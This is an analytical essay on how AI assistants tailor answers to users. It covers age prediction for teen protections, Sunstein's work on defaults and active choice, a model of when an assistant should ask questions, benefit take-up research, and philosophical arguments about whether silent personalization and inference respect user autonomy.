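Predicting users' ages is more robust than asking for them in one respect, because a minor can no longer pass as an adult just by entering a false birth date. Prediction can still fail, as Common Sense Media found, and adults who gave their true age may have to prove it.

OpenAI says teenagers need different protections because they differ from adults in how they perceive risk, control impulses and respond to their peers. It adds that identifying minors lets it give adults more freedom. Prediction is also arguably better for privacy than requiring everyone to verify their age, which would make all 95 adults in the example provide a selfie or a document. With prediction, at most 4.75 of them have a reason to do so. The rest give Persona nothing, though OpenAI still analyzes how they use their accounts.

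Critics object to both kinds of data collection. Biometric Update argues that the prediction system collects more and more information about users' behavior, which OpenAI can also use to refine its model. It also criticizes OpenAI for calling the selfie check fast and simple without clearly labeling it biometrics or facial recognition. Some users in TechRadar's report suspect OpenAI is preparing to demand identification from everyone. One wrote, "I understand why they're doing this, but please find a less invasive way."

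Flagged adults don't have to verify their age if they keep the teen protections, although the help page mentions a separate notice that makes verification compulsory for some accounts. Persona also deletes the images, which limits the risk. But an adult who wants her previous access back has to give more personal data to correct a mistake she didn't make. If OpenAI published how often it flags adults, she could judge whether that burden was proportionate.

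Advocates for children want the opposite of what many of these users want. Fowler, who ran the tests with colleagues at Common Sense Media, argues that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving anyone access. Stronger checks would probably catch more minors, but OpenAI would also ask more adults for documents.

### Why tone and detail are different

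A teenager cannot choose the adult version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI decides whether to believe her stated age, but she can still choose how ChatGPT talks to her. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky found that the teen settings include a "friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

It makes sense for ChatGPT to accept a user's stated preference about tone without checking it because a false preference, unlike a false age, gets her nothing. No document records how much detail a person likes, so Persona, the company that verifies ages for ChatGPT, would have nothing to check. And if ChatGPT wrongly guesses how much detail she wants, she can ask for a longer answer without proving anything about herself.

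OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases also would not work for deciding how much detail to give. The company can argue that leaving a minor unprotected is worse than restricting an adult, but giving too little detail is not reliably safer than giving too much. A simple answer might leave out something a patient needs to know, while a technical one might confuse her.

Even a correct age is a poor guide to how complex an answer should be. Common Sense Media compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language or complexity. It also ran the same mental health prompts on teen accounts before and after the August launch. Although ChatGPT had the right age category, its average reply became harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on a standard readability formula. Replies also became about half as long. OpenAI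 may have changed the underlying model between the tests, so the new teen settings may not be the cause.

Tone itself can pose risks for teenagers. Torney and Radesky warn that a warm, customizable voice can have a strong emotional effect on them, even if ChatGPT says it has no feelings. If they are right, OpenAI may have reason to limit how much warmth minors can select, which would give teenagers who want more a reason to lie about their age.

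## When is a question or a menu worth the user's effort?

Most users have no reason to mislead an assistant about how they want it to respond. The main argument against asking them is that answering takes effort, and many people would rather get on with their task.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compares three ways of deciding what someone gets. An *impersonal default* gives everyone the same thing unless they change it. *Active choosing* makes each person decide. A *personalized default* starts each person with whatever seems to suit her, inferred from her past choices or from people like her.

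Sunstein argues that the best approach depends on two costs. *Decision costs* are the time and effort people spend choosing, and *error costs* are the harm they suffer from ending up with the wrong thing. For example, suppose 70 of 100 users want short answers and 30 want long ones. Choosing takes a user 2 units of effort, and getting the wrong length does her 10 units of harm. Nobody changes a default, and 5 of every 100 people who have to choose pick the wrong option.

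| Approach | Decision costs | Error costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers for everyone | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Everyone has to choose | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Personalized default, right for 90 users | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Personalized default, right for 70 users | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The ranking changes easily. If the wrong length counted as a burden of only 3 per user, the total burden would be 90 for giving everyone short answers and 215 for active choosing, so asking would not be worthwhile. If the options were so confusing that 20 people picked the wrong one, the total for active choosing would be 400, more than for any other approach in the table.

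By the same logic, Sunstein prefers an impersonal default to active choosing when the subject is unfamiliar, people would rather not choose and their needs are similar. He prefers active choosing when people know the subject, want to decide and differ from one another, and when whoever would set the default knows little about them. *Active Choosing or Default Rules* points out that insisting on a choice can itself be paternalistic, because some people choose not to choose. Personalized defaults do better than impersonal ones when people differ. They also do better than active choosing, but only if they are accurate, people can opt out and the designer is trustworthy.

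Those are demanding conditions for an AI assistant, since Jiang and colleagues found that models often misjudge users who defy a stereotype. Sunstein also concedes that personalized defaults don't help people learn about their options. In his 2012 draft, he credits them with almost all the advantages of active choosing, while the abstract of the published version, *Deciding by Default*, says "most (not all)". New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice* argues that he is still too cautious, since a sophisticated default could be designed to include some variety. That would expose people to new things but not give them practice in deciding.

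### A model of when to ask

Sunstein mostly treats each choice separately, but one answer can reveal a lot about a user's other preferences. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*. In one of their examples, a traveler asks an assistant to plan a trip to a city she doesn't know. Visitors tend to like either museums and historical sites or restaurants and cafes. If the assistant asks her to choose between one museum and one cafe, it can guess most of the rest of her itinerary.

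In the model, a user has *n* preferences, each of which is 0 or 1. She belongs to one of two clusters. A share α of users start with all 0s, and the rest start with all 1s. Each preference then flips with probability *p*, which is less than one half, so most users have a few tastes that are unusual for their cluster. The assistant knows α and *p* but not which cluster a user is in. It asks about *k* of her preferences and guesses the others. If *B* is the number of wrong guesses, her utility is

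U = n − k − B

Answering a question therefore burdens the user as much as a wrong guess does, so a question is worth asking only if the answer also improves the assistant's guesses about the user's other preferences.

Suppose there are 10 preferences, 80% of users are in the majority cluster and each preference flips with probability 0.1. If the assistant asks nothing, it does best to treat everyone as a typical majority user. It is then wrong about 1 preference in 10 for majority users and 9 in 10 for minority users. If it asks one question, it should believe the answer. A minority answer comes from a minority user with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and from an unusual majority user with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the first is more likely. The assistant identifies the user's cluster correctly 90% of the time, whichever cluster she is in, and expects to be wrong about 0.9 of the remaining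 9 preferences when it is right about the cluster and 8.1 when it is not. Her expected utility is

10 − 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 8.1) = 7.38

The table shows expected utility for up to three questions.

| Questions | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 7.14 | 5.98 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 |

One question lowers the average by only 0.02 and closes the gap between the clusters, but it reduces majority users' expected utility from 9 to 7.38. A second question reopens part of the gap, because the assistant classifies anyone who gives one answer of each kind as a majority user.

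Although the two clusters have equal averages, individual users fare differently. After one question, the 90% of users who gave an answer typical of their cluster can expect 8.1, and the 10% who did not can expect 0.9. Asking therefore halves the share of users whom the assistant badly misjudges, from 20% to 10%, but most of them now come from the majority. For example, a traveler who loves cafes but happened to prefer the one museum in the question would get an itinerary full of museums. An assistant could reduce this risk by letting her reject the plan, but the model doesn't include that option.

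The best number of questions also depends on how much effort each answer takes. Suppose the effort of answering a question is *c* instead of 1. In this example, asking one question is better than asking none if *c* is below 0.98, and two questions are best if *c* is between about 0.24 and 0.53. Tapping one of two buttons might take that little effort, while typing an explanation of one's tastes could easily be more trouble than a wrong guess.

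### When asking helps the average user, and when it helps the minority

In the example, asking and guessing are almost equally good because the majority's 80% share is close to the tipping point. If the clusters were the same size, one question would raise average utility from 5 to 7.38. If 95% of users were in the majority, a single answer typical of the minority would more likely come from an unusual majority user than from a minority user, so the assistant would ignore it and the question would be wasted.

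Park and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. When the assistant aims for the highest average utility, its best policy is to work out which cluster the user more likely belongs to and guess all her preferences from that. With two equal clusters and more than two preferences, asking one question is best at some values of *p* and asking none is best at others. When *p* is near one half, a user's answer reveals almost nothing about her other tastes. When one cluster is much larger, never asking can be best whatever *p* is, as they show for clusters of 90% and 10% with 3 or 6 preferences. With 30 preferences, each answer can improve more guesses, and two or more questions are sometimes worth asking.

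An assistant that maximizes average utility will therefore ignore a small enough minority, even if a single question would identify most of its members. To count this as a cost, Park and colleagues use a standard measure of social welfare,

W = (1 / (1 − γ)) × E[ΣU^(1−γ)]

where E is the expected value and γ is the degree of aversion to inequality. If γ is 0, only the average matters. As γ rises, the measure gives more weight to users with low utility. A mild aversion is enough to change the answer in the worked example, where one question is better than none if γ is 0.5.

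Inequality aversion also changes how the assistant should guess. It may do best to hedge between clusters rather than commit to one, for example by filling half an itinerary with museums and half with cafes. If only the worst outcome matters and the assistant has asked about no more than half of the preferences, each number of 1s in the user's answers leads to a different set of guesses.

In this model, as concern for equality (γ) increases, the best number of questions first rises and then falls back to zero for some values of *p*. It falls because the worst outcome is for every guess to be wrong, which is less likely when there are more guesses. Asking about everything makes users equal, but in the basic model it gives each of them a utility of zero, since answering *n* questions lowers utility as much as *n* wrong guesses. The variety of the assistant's outputs can rise and then fall in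 the same way, because an assistant that stops asking has less basis for treating people differently.

Park and colleagues then tested the idea on 5,000 people's real rankings of 10 kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and applied a penalty of 0.3 per question. A decision tree chose the questions that revealed the most about the remaining answers. Average utility was highest with four questions, although the first two added less than their penalty. With γ at 5, the best number was nine, and with γ at 10 it was all ten.

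In the sushi test, each question lowers a person's utility by 0.3, so answering ten leaves everyone with a utility of 7. But each person likes exactly two kinds, so a system that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" ten times would be wrong twice for each person and leave everyone with 8. That outcome is just as equal and better for everyone. The test supports the claim that the right number of questions depends on how much one cares about inequality, but not the claim that strong egalitarians should ask about everything. It also used recorded rankings, so nobody actually had to answer the questions.

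The model leaves out much of what happens in a conversation. Its assistant knows exactly how common each kind of user is, while a real one relies on incomplete and biased data. Park and colleagues also point out that they treat answering as equal effort for every user. A newly diagnosed patient typing with one hand would find a question more tiresome than someone at a desk would, and she may also have more to lose from a wrong guess.

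Assistants already ask users questions, but no obvious calculation determines how many. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, found that the AI asked a personal question within its first three messages in 42 of 75 transcripts. The number of questions varies widely between models. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave three open models the same task, in which a robot's plan might not match a person's goals. Gemma asked two questions on average, Qwen four and Mistral six. Most of the questions were about whether the plan served the goals, and fewer than a fifth of Qwen's were purely about what the goals were. Asking more questions may therefore tell the assistant little about what the person wants.

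### Why people leave settings alone

If most people ignore a menu, it affects them mainly through its default, even though a menu they can ignore seems to avoid asking too much of them.

Sunstein describes two neighboring US states that offered drivers the same choice between a cheaper insurance policy and one with a fuller right to sue. In New Jersey, the cheaper policy was the default, and about 20% of drivers chose the full right. In Pennsylvania, the full right was the default, and 75% kept it. Drivers in the two states probably did not differ that much in how they felt about lawsuits.

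He gives three reasons for this. Changing a default takes thought, so people put it off. They may also read the default as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do. Finally, the default sets the point from which they measure gains and losses, and people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. All three reasons could apply to an assistant's settings. A ChatGPT user might never get round to comparing the personalities, might assume that OpenAI made Default the default because it is best, or might worry about what she would lose by switching to Efficient.

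Defaults are weaker when people know what they want. In the US both spouses keep their names unless they act, yet about 80% of women who marry change theirs. Many people also reject defaults that are clearly wrong for them. When a British savings plan enrolled employees at an unusually high contribution rate, 12% of their pay before tax, only about a quarter were still contributing at that rate after a year. Those who kept the default rate tended to have lower incomes. Sunstein suggests that they may have had too many other worries to think about it, or less confidence in their own judgment. If so, a poor default does the most harm to people already under strain, and their failure to change it is not good evidence that it suits them.

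No public figure seems to exist for how many people change the settings of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The nearest evidence is about memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for 4.64% of them. Dash and colleagues found almost the same share in a smaller set of records. These figures cover only one kind of instruction, and a user who never asks ChatGPT to remember anything may still have written careful custom instructions. But they suggest that few users will do by hand what a system already does for them.

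### Are there too many options?

Some people ignore menus because there is too much to choose from. The best-known evidence for this *choice overload* is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They let grocery shoppers taste jams from a display of either 6 or 24. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one.

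Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues later combined the results of 50 experiments, some of which showed overload and some the opposite, and found an average effect close to zero in their 2010 analysis. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues concluded that overload is real and is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult or people are unsure what they prefer.

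ChatGPT offers only seven personalities, so the number of options alone is unlikely to put people off. A more plausible obstacle is that people may not know what they prefer, like a newly diagnosed patient who can't yet say how much clinical detail she wants.

A better question can help in that case. The traveler in Park and colleagues' example doesn't know whether she is a museum person in this city, but she can say which of two places appeals to her more. Park and colleagues also say that people may not respond well to being asked whether an email should be polite, but can say whether it should open with a greeting or go straight to the subject. An assistant could ask the patient whether she would like to see the figures on stroke risk, which is easier to answer than whether she prefers "clinical detail" in general. It would then have to infer the rest from her answer.

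### Who likes to customize?

People also differ in whether they want to do the tailoring themselves. In *Personalization versus Customization* (2010), S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe had people use a news website that they could customize, that tailored itself to them, or that offered neither option. Skilled and enthusiastic technology users ("power users") rated the content more highly when they could customize the site, while other users preferred the version that tailored itself.

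In a second experiment, Sundar and Marathe told half the participants that the site might use information about their browsing and the other half that it would not. The original pattern held in the first group but reversed in the second. Power users may therefore have liked customizing partly because they distrusted the alternative, not because they enjoy adjusting settings. If so, the most expert users might be happy to leave the tailoring to the system once they were convinced that the provider protected their data.

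The study is old, and a news site is much simpler than an AI assistant. Still, it suggests that designers, who are nearly all power users, may overestimate how much other people want a settings page. *Proactive vs. reactive personalization* also points out that a system that waits for users to express their preferences before tailoring anything has to keep asking them to act, which can spoil the experience.

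Customizing can have benefits besides a better fit. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of why people customize social AI, cites earlier research in which users who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. These effects make satisfaction an unreliable guide to whether a menu works. A user may rate an assistant highly because she set it up herself, even if its answers are no better.

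### What makes a menu easy to search

The layout of a menu can matter more than its length. Yang and Dworczak (2026), in *Searchable Menus*, start from the observation that a buyer who can't easily find the option she prefers may choose unpredictably, delay or give up. They call a menu *searchable* if its options can be ordered so that any buyer can find her best option in the whole menu just by comparing neighbors. She starts anywhere, moves to a neighboring option if it is better, and stops when neither neighbor is better.

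A finite menu has this property if, for any three consecutive options, everyone who prefers the third to the second also prefers the second to the first. Levels of detail meet this requirement because a user who prefers a long answer to a medium one will also prefer a medium one to a short one, so she can keep asking for more until she has had enough. Yang and Dworczak prove that a suitable order always exists when people differ along a single dimension and their preferences satisfy the single-crossing condition.

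Personalities are likely to fail the test. Suppose a menu lists Professional, Friendly and Quirky in that order, and a user likes either plain seriousness or outright jokes but can't stand ordinary friendliness. She starts at Professional, finds Friendly worse and stops, although she would have liked Quirky best. A different order would work for her but not for someone else. With seven options, she can try them all, so the failure matters little, but with hundreds of styles she would probably never find the right one.

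ChatGPT's finer controls, such as those for warmth and emojis, are easier to search. Four controls with three levels each make 81 combinations, but a user can adjust one control at a time instead of comparing them all. Yang and Dworczak call a menu *grid-searchable* if adjusting the controls separately always leads to the best combination. This holds when her preferences about one control don't depend on the others. Separate adjustments can fail if, for example, she likes emojis only when the tone is warm. Starting from a cool tone without emojis, she might find that adding either one makes the replies worse, and never discover that she would like both.

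The requirement also limits what a seller can offer. If a seller has several products and people value them differently, the most profitable menu may have infinitely many options. The most profitable searchable menu is a series of upgrades, where each tier offers at least as much of everything as the one below and there are no more paid tiers than products. Subscription plans with a basic, a middle and a top tier resemble this. If a provider can also impose burdens such as paperwork, the best searchable menu offers a single way to qualify, with one price and one fixed set of requirements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for security researchers, however, have several levels with different requirements.

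These results apply to ideal users, who can always tell which of two neighboring options they prefer, but a user who sees only the options' labels often can't tell.

### Who is lost when people have to apply

There are no large experiments on who fails to find an assistant's settings, but economists have studied a similar problem in benefit programs. A program that infers eligibility can wrongly reject eligible people, and one that relies on self-selection can miss those who never apply. Kleven and Kopczuk count both as errors.

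In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) worked with the Indonesian government to compare the two in a program that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. Officials could not observe how much a household consumed, so they estimated it from about 30 visible facts, such as the type of roof and whether the family owned a motorbike. In 200 villages, officials followed their usual procedure of listing households that might be poor, interviewing them at home and enrolling those that passed. In another 200, families had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test. Applying cost them about $1.70 in time and money.

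Poor families were more likely to apply. At the 5th percentile of consumption, 61% applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Requiring applications also improved targeting. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the benefit in villages where people had to apply, compared with 7% where officials chose whom to interview. In the richer half, who should have received nothing, 1% received it where people had to apply and 2.5% where officials chose. In the published version, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) calculate that requiring applications reduced the poverty gap by 29% to 41% more than the usual procedure with the same budget.

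Even so, most of the poorest families got nothing. Of every 100, about 40 did not apply, and about 44 applied but failed the test or the later check. Self-selection and inference therefore excluded roughly equal numbers of the people the program was for.

The applications screened people somewhat differently from Nichols and Zeckhauser's ordeals. When Alatas and colleagues moved the registration site farther away, fewer people applied, but the mix of rich and poor hardly changed. Their estimates suggest that richer families stayed away because they expected to fail the test, so applying was not worth even a small effort. The improvement came from combining a mild burden with a test whose result people could roughly predict.

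Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, identified about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but did not receive it. The average benefit for older recipients is about $1,500 a year, or 15% of household income. One third of the group got a letter saying they probably qualified, usually with a reminder postcard. Another third got a similar letter with a number to call for help with the application, and the rest got nothing.

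After nine months, 6% of those who received nothing were enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got the letter and 18% of those who could also get help. Information alone cost about $20 per extra person enrolled, while information and help cost about $60. Leaving out the postcard reduced the letter's effect by about a fifth, so some people evidently just hadn't paid attention the first time.

Making the choice easier helped many people, but those who enrolled because of a letter were less needy than those who enrolled without one. They had higher incomes and better health, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. About 70% of those who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo find signs that people underestimate what they would gain by applying, and that the neediest underestimate it most.

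### How similar are benefit programs and settings?

The comparison works best for explaining why people don't act. A user may leave a setting alone because she doesn't know it exists, expects little from it or has more urgent things to do. The Pennsylvania results give some reason to think these obstacles are greatest for people under strain. If so, a notice saying "You can change how detailed answers are" might mostly attract confident users who were already doing fairly well. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI assistant.

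The Indonesian study is a much weaker argument for putting obstacles in users' way. A government with a limited budget has to keep richer families out of a benefit program, but an AI provider has no reason to keep anyone away from a style setting, so making the setting hard to find burdens users without usefully screening anyone out. The improvement in Indonesia also depended on a test that richer families expected to fail, and there is no test for preferring short answers. Access to help with cyberattacks is closer to a benefit program, since it has eligibility rules, a check and applicants whom the provider wants to discourage.

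A family that missed registration in Indonesia could also lose up to six years of payments, while a user who dislikes an assistant's answer can ask for another within seconds. A bad default therefore does her less harm, but she also has less reason to look for the setting, and a small loss in every conversation can add up.

Assistants also have an advantage over benefit offices because they are already talking to the people they might otherwise miss. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo could not help people who did not call. An assistant can ask a user whether she wants the figures on stroke risk when her answer would make a difference, without waiting for her to open a settings page.

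## Does silent tailoring violate a user's autonomy?

An assistant that correctly guesses what a user needs spares her the effort of answering a question. Some people would still object if it guessed without telling her, even if the guess improved its answer. They would probably say the assistant had failed to respect her autonomy.

The three main arguments that silent tailoring violates a user's autonomy concern whether she understands her situation, whether someone is steering her decisions, and whether she controls what she reveals about herself. None shows that all silent tailoring is wrong, but each gives a good reason to object to some of it.

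### What autonomy is

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. This does not require people to examine every decision. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say it is enough that a person could, if asked, give rough reasons for what she did and endorse them.

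Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason someone's own. Harry Frankfurt's answer relies on desires about desires. Suppose that at three in the morning, a newly diagnosed patient keeps asking an assistant about strokes. She wants to go on reading but wishes this desire did not control her. On Frankfurt's view, she is not acting freely, because she is moved by a desire she does not want to be moved by. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers have used his idea to explain autonomy.

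One difficulty is what it means to identify with a desire. An addict can recognize a craving as hers without controlling it. But if she must approve of a desire for it to count as her own, almost nobody is autonomous, since people have many traits they don't fully approve of. Partly for this reason, Gerald Dworkin dropped the identification requirement from his theory, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. His revised version requires only that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with her desires.

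Another difficulty is that manipulation can shape what people endorse, so some philosophers ask how a person came to have her desires. For example, a user may sincerely approve of an assistant's flattering tone only because she has had a year to get used to it.

Joseph Raz thinks an autonomous person is part author of her own life, which requires the ability to reason, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and he can still reason, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because he has almost nothing to choose between.

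In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch separates two values that people often treat as one. *Non-alienation* means living in line with one's deep commitments, and *sovereignty* means having the final say. In his example, he is committed to a diet but is about to eat a dessert when his son takes it away. The son helps Enoch live by his commitments but denies him the final say. An assistant that silently gives a patient all the detail she values also serves her commitments without consulting her, but it does not overrule her, since she can still ask for a shorter answer.

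### The covertness argument

In a 1971 essay on privacy, the philosopher Stanley Benn argued that spying on people wrongs them even if it does them no harm and they never find out. Someone who believes she is alone decides what to do on that basis. A person who secretly watches her deceives her about the situation in which she is acting. Applied to an assistant, the argument runs:

1. A person can decide for herself only if she roughly understands the situation in which she is acting.
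2. Anyone who secretly observes her deceives her about that situation.
3. An assistant that silently infers a user's traits is secretly observing her.

Therefore, silent inference undermines her ability to decide for herself.

The assistant probably doesn't observe the user secretly, since she sent it the message and knows it will read it. She doesn't know what it concludes about her, but people draw unspoken conclusions about each other all the time. A good teacher sees a blank look and tries a simpler example. A friend senses that someone is grieving and avoids certain subjects. Neither announces the inference, and doing so might be unkind. They deceive nobody, because people expect teachers and friends to behave this way.

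Nobody knows everything that influences them, Susser and colleagues explain, but people manage because their assumptions about those influences are usually reliable. In their example, a smoker who sees a graphic health warning on a packet understands roughly who put it there and why. If she later learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the warning, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, her assumptions would have been wrong and she would rightly feel manipulated.

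By this standard, an assistant that answers a technical question in technical language hides nothing, because people expect a reply to suit the message. The patient whose spelling mistakes led to a shorter answer has a stronger complaint. She probably assumes that anyone who asked about atrial fibrillation would get the same answer, so she may conclude that there is little more to know. Unlike a pupil who can see the teacher give the rest of the class a harder explanation, she sees only her own answers. The argument is most convincing when tailoring changes the substance of an answer and the user mistakes the tailored answer for the standard one.

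Intention matters too. Benn's spy hides on purpose, and Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden in the relevant sense only if someone intends it to be. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a nurse assisting in an operation, who isn't hiding anything even though the patient may not notice what the nurse does. Similarly, spelling mistakes can change a model's answer without anyone planning it. But if a company knows that its model simplifies answers for people who misspell words and says nothing, it is choosing to keep its users uninformed.

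Friends and teachers can also explain why they tailored what they said. A pupil who asks why she got the easy example will usually get an honest answer, but a user who asks an AI assistant a similar question may not, because even ChatGPT's list of sources covers stored information rather than how her spelling affected the response.

### The manipulation argument

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late could persuade them by pointing out that they would earn more commission, or by offering overtime pay. She could also threaten to fire them, which would be coercion if it left them no other acceptable option. In both cases the staff understand what she is doing and take it into account. A manipulator prevents this by influencing people without their awareness.

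Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a bad mood, and Susser and colleagues worry more when the influence targets a particular person, but their definition requires only that the influence be hidden. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they include the exploitation of vulnerabilities in their definition of online manipulation.

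In an example from the longer paper, you love martinis but have good reason not to drink. One group of friends tempts you with martinis. You know what they are doing, so this is not manipulation. Another group knows that you worry about your weight, and quietly shares articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You decide not to drink, and although you agree that this is the better decision, Susser and colleagues still say that the second group manipulated you.

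If they are right, there is a simple argument against silent tailoring:

1. Influencing a person's decisions while hiding the influence is manipulation.
2. Manipulating someone violates her autonomy, even if she benefits.
3. Silent tailoring influences a user's decisions while hiding the influence.

Therefore, silent tailoring violates her autonomy.

An assistant could easily act like the second group of friends. It might infer that a user worries about her weight and start adding calorie counts to cocktail recipes. The counts could be accurate and useful, but on this account the assistant would be manipulating her if the provider had designed it to change what she drinks without her noticing.

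Klenk argues that hidden influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. People can use guilt to manipulate someone who sees exactly what they are doing. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who sees the influence either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in to a bad reason, which makes it persuasion. This seems to stretch the meaning of both "coercion" and "persuasion". Klenk proposes that manipulation is "careless influence", roughly influence by someone who doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons for their own actions.

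These accounts can disagree about the same assistant. Suppose an assistant silently uses simple words so that a patient can understand why her doctor recommends a blood thinner. The influence is hidden, but its purpose is to help her see the reasons, so Klenk would not call it manipulation. Suppose another assistant tells a user that it has adopted a warmer tone because she seems lonely, and that lonely users keep their subscriptions longer when it does this. Klenk's account better explains what is wrong here, because the provider hides nothing but doesn't care whether she has good reason to stay.

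Much silent tailoring isn't manipulation on either account, because it doesn't steer the user toward a particular decision. Writing "irregular heartbeat" instead of "arrhythmia" doesn't push a patient toward one treatment. The friends who shared the articles, by contrast, had a plan for what you would do that evening. Providers sometimes have plans too, and may want a user to renew her subscription, click on an advertisement or keep talking.

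Susser and colleagues' discussion of Uber helps show when such plans become manipulative. When drivers tried to log off, Uber's app sometimes told them they were close to an arbitrary target, such as $330 in earnings. The messages took advantage of people's attachment to goals, but Susser and colleagues conclude that they were not manipulative, because drivers could see what was happening and the messages were not closely targeted at individuals. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver had bills to pay. Similarly, an assistant that suggests an upgrade to everyone may be annoying, but it exploits a user if it waits to make the suggestion until it infers that she is anxious about a deadline.

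Telling the user about tailoring may not remove every objection. An employer might openly make a pension plan the default because most people stick with defaults. The employer deceives nobody, and anyone can easily opt out, but Enoch thinks this still doesn't fully respect people's autonomy. An employee may get the savings she values and keep the final say, but the two aren't connected in the right way, because her savings result from the default rather than her own decision to save. He compares this to theories of knowledge on which a true belief may not count as knowledge, depending on how the person came to hold it. If he is right, a label such as "simplified for you" makes tailoring more honest but doesn't make it the user's own choice.

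Sunstein argues in *Autonomy by Default* that a default violates autonomy only if it takes away something people should lose only by explicit consent, such as money or, perhaps, their organs. No plausible view of autonomy requires an employer to ask each employee whether the printer should use both sides of the paper. Defaults can even increase autonomy, because they leave people free to think about what matters more to them. The tone and length of an assistant's answers seem more like the printer setting than like money or organs. Leaving out a patient's risk of stroke is different, because she may need to know it to decide about her treatment.

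### The self-presentation argument

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that people need privacy in order to have different kinds of relationships. A lawyer may joke with her friends, be formal with clients, and tell her doctor things she would not tell her friends or clients. These differences help make each relationship what it is, and she could not maintain them if everyone knew everything about her. In 2015 Andrei Marmor based the right to privacy on people's interest in a reasonable amount of control over how they present themselves to others.

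This suggests a third argument:

1. Part of running one's own life is controlling which sides of oneself one shows to whom.
2. An assistant reduces a user's control when it infers things she did not tell it.
3. If it does this silently, she cannot regain control by correcting it or writing differently.

Therefore, silent inference violates her autonomy.

Nobody has complete control over what other people infer about them. An accent can reveal where someone grew up, and tired eyes can reveal a bad night. Marmor claims that people have a right only to reasonable control over how they present themselves, and that others violate their privacy by unduly interfering with that control. Merely learning something about a person need not do so. It isn't obvious that drawing conclusions from a message the user chose to send is interference. Much inference also only interprets a request. A user loses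 no control over her self-presentation when an assistant works out that by "bank" she means a riverbank.

The argument is stronger when users can't predict what an assistant will infer, because they can then hardly control the impression they give. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, imagine a user called Alice who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From this, a model could infer her position at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. They cite earlier research in which people struggled to anticipate what a model could infer from their writing, or to rewrite it to prevent the inference.

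Memory creates a further problem because it lets an assistant combine what a user says about work, a divorce and a rash. She would ordinarily discuss these subjects with different people, who would not share what she told them with one another. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember "stuff about family or any sort of emotional things".

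However, Rachels and Marmor were writing about how people present themselves to other people. If no human sees an inference about a user and it affects only the answers she receives, it is unclear whether she has presented herself to anyone. That doubt weakens once the inference reaches the company's staff, an advertiser, or a colleague who can see her screen. The argument therefore gives users more reason to object to stored and shared inferences than to a guess that affects one reply.

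### What users said when they saw the inferences

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and shows the messages behind each one. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant picked one inference to rate from each of six categories, such as interests and relationships. The tool then added the remaining inference it classed as most sensitive in each category. One participant had only eleven to rate, so the total was 215.

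Participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, rating their comfort at 3.97 out of 5 on average. They reported much more interest than distress, and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 rated their comfort at 1 or 2 for at least one inference. One woman said, "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI," after seeing an inference about how she had persevered under strain, which was based on what she had told ChatGPT about caregiving and her studies.

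Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when those inferences also surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.82 for the 82 that scored lowest on both measures. When an inference was both intrusive and surprising, participants were concerned less about what the system had inferred than about how it could have done so, a concern that fifteen of them raised. This fits the covertness argument, since people were most uncomfortable when they had not understood what they were revealing.

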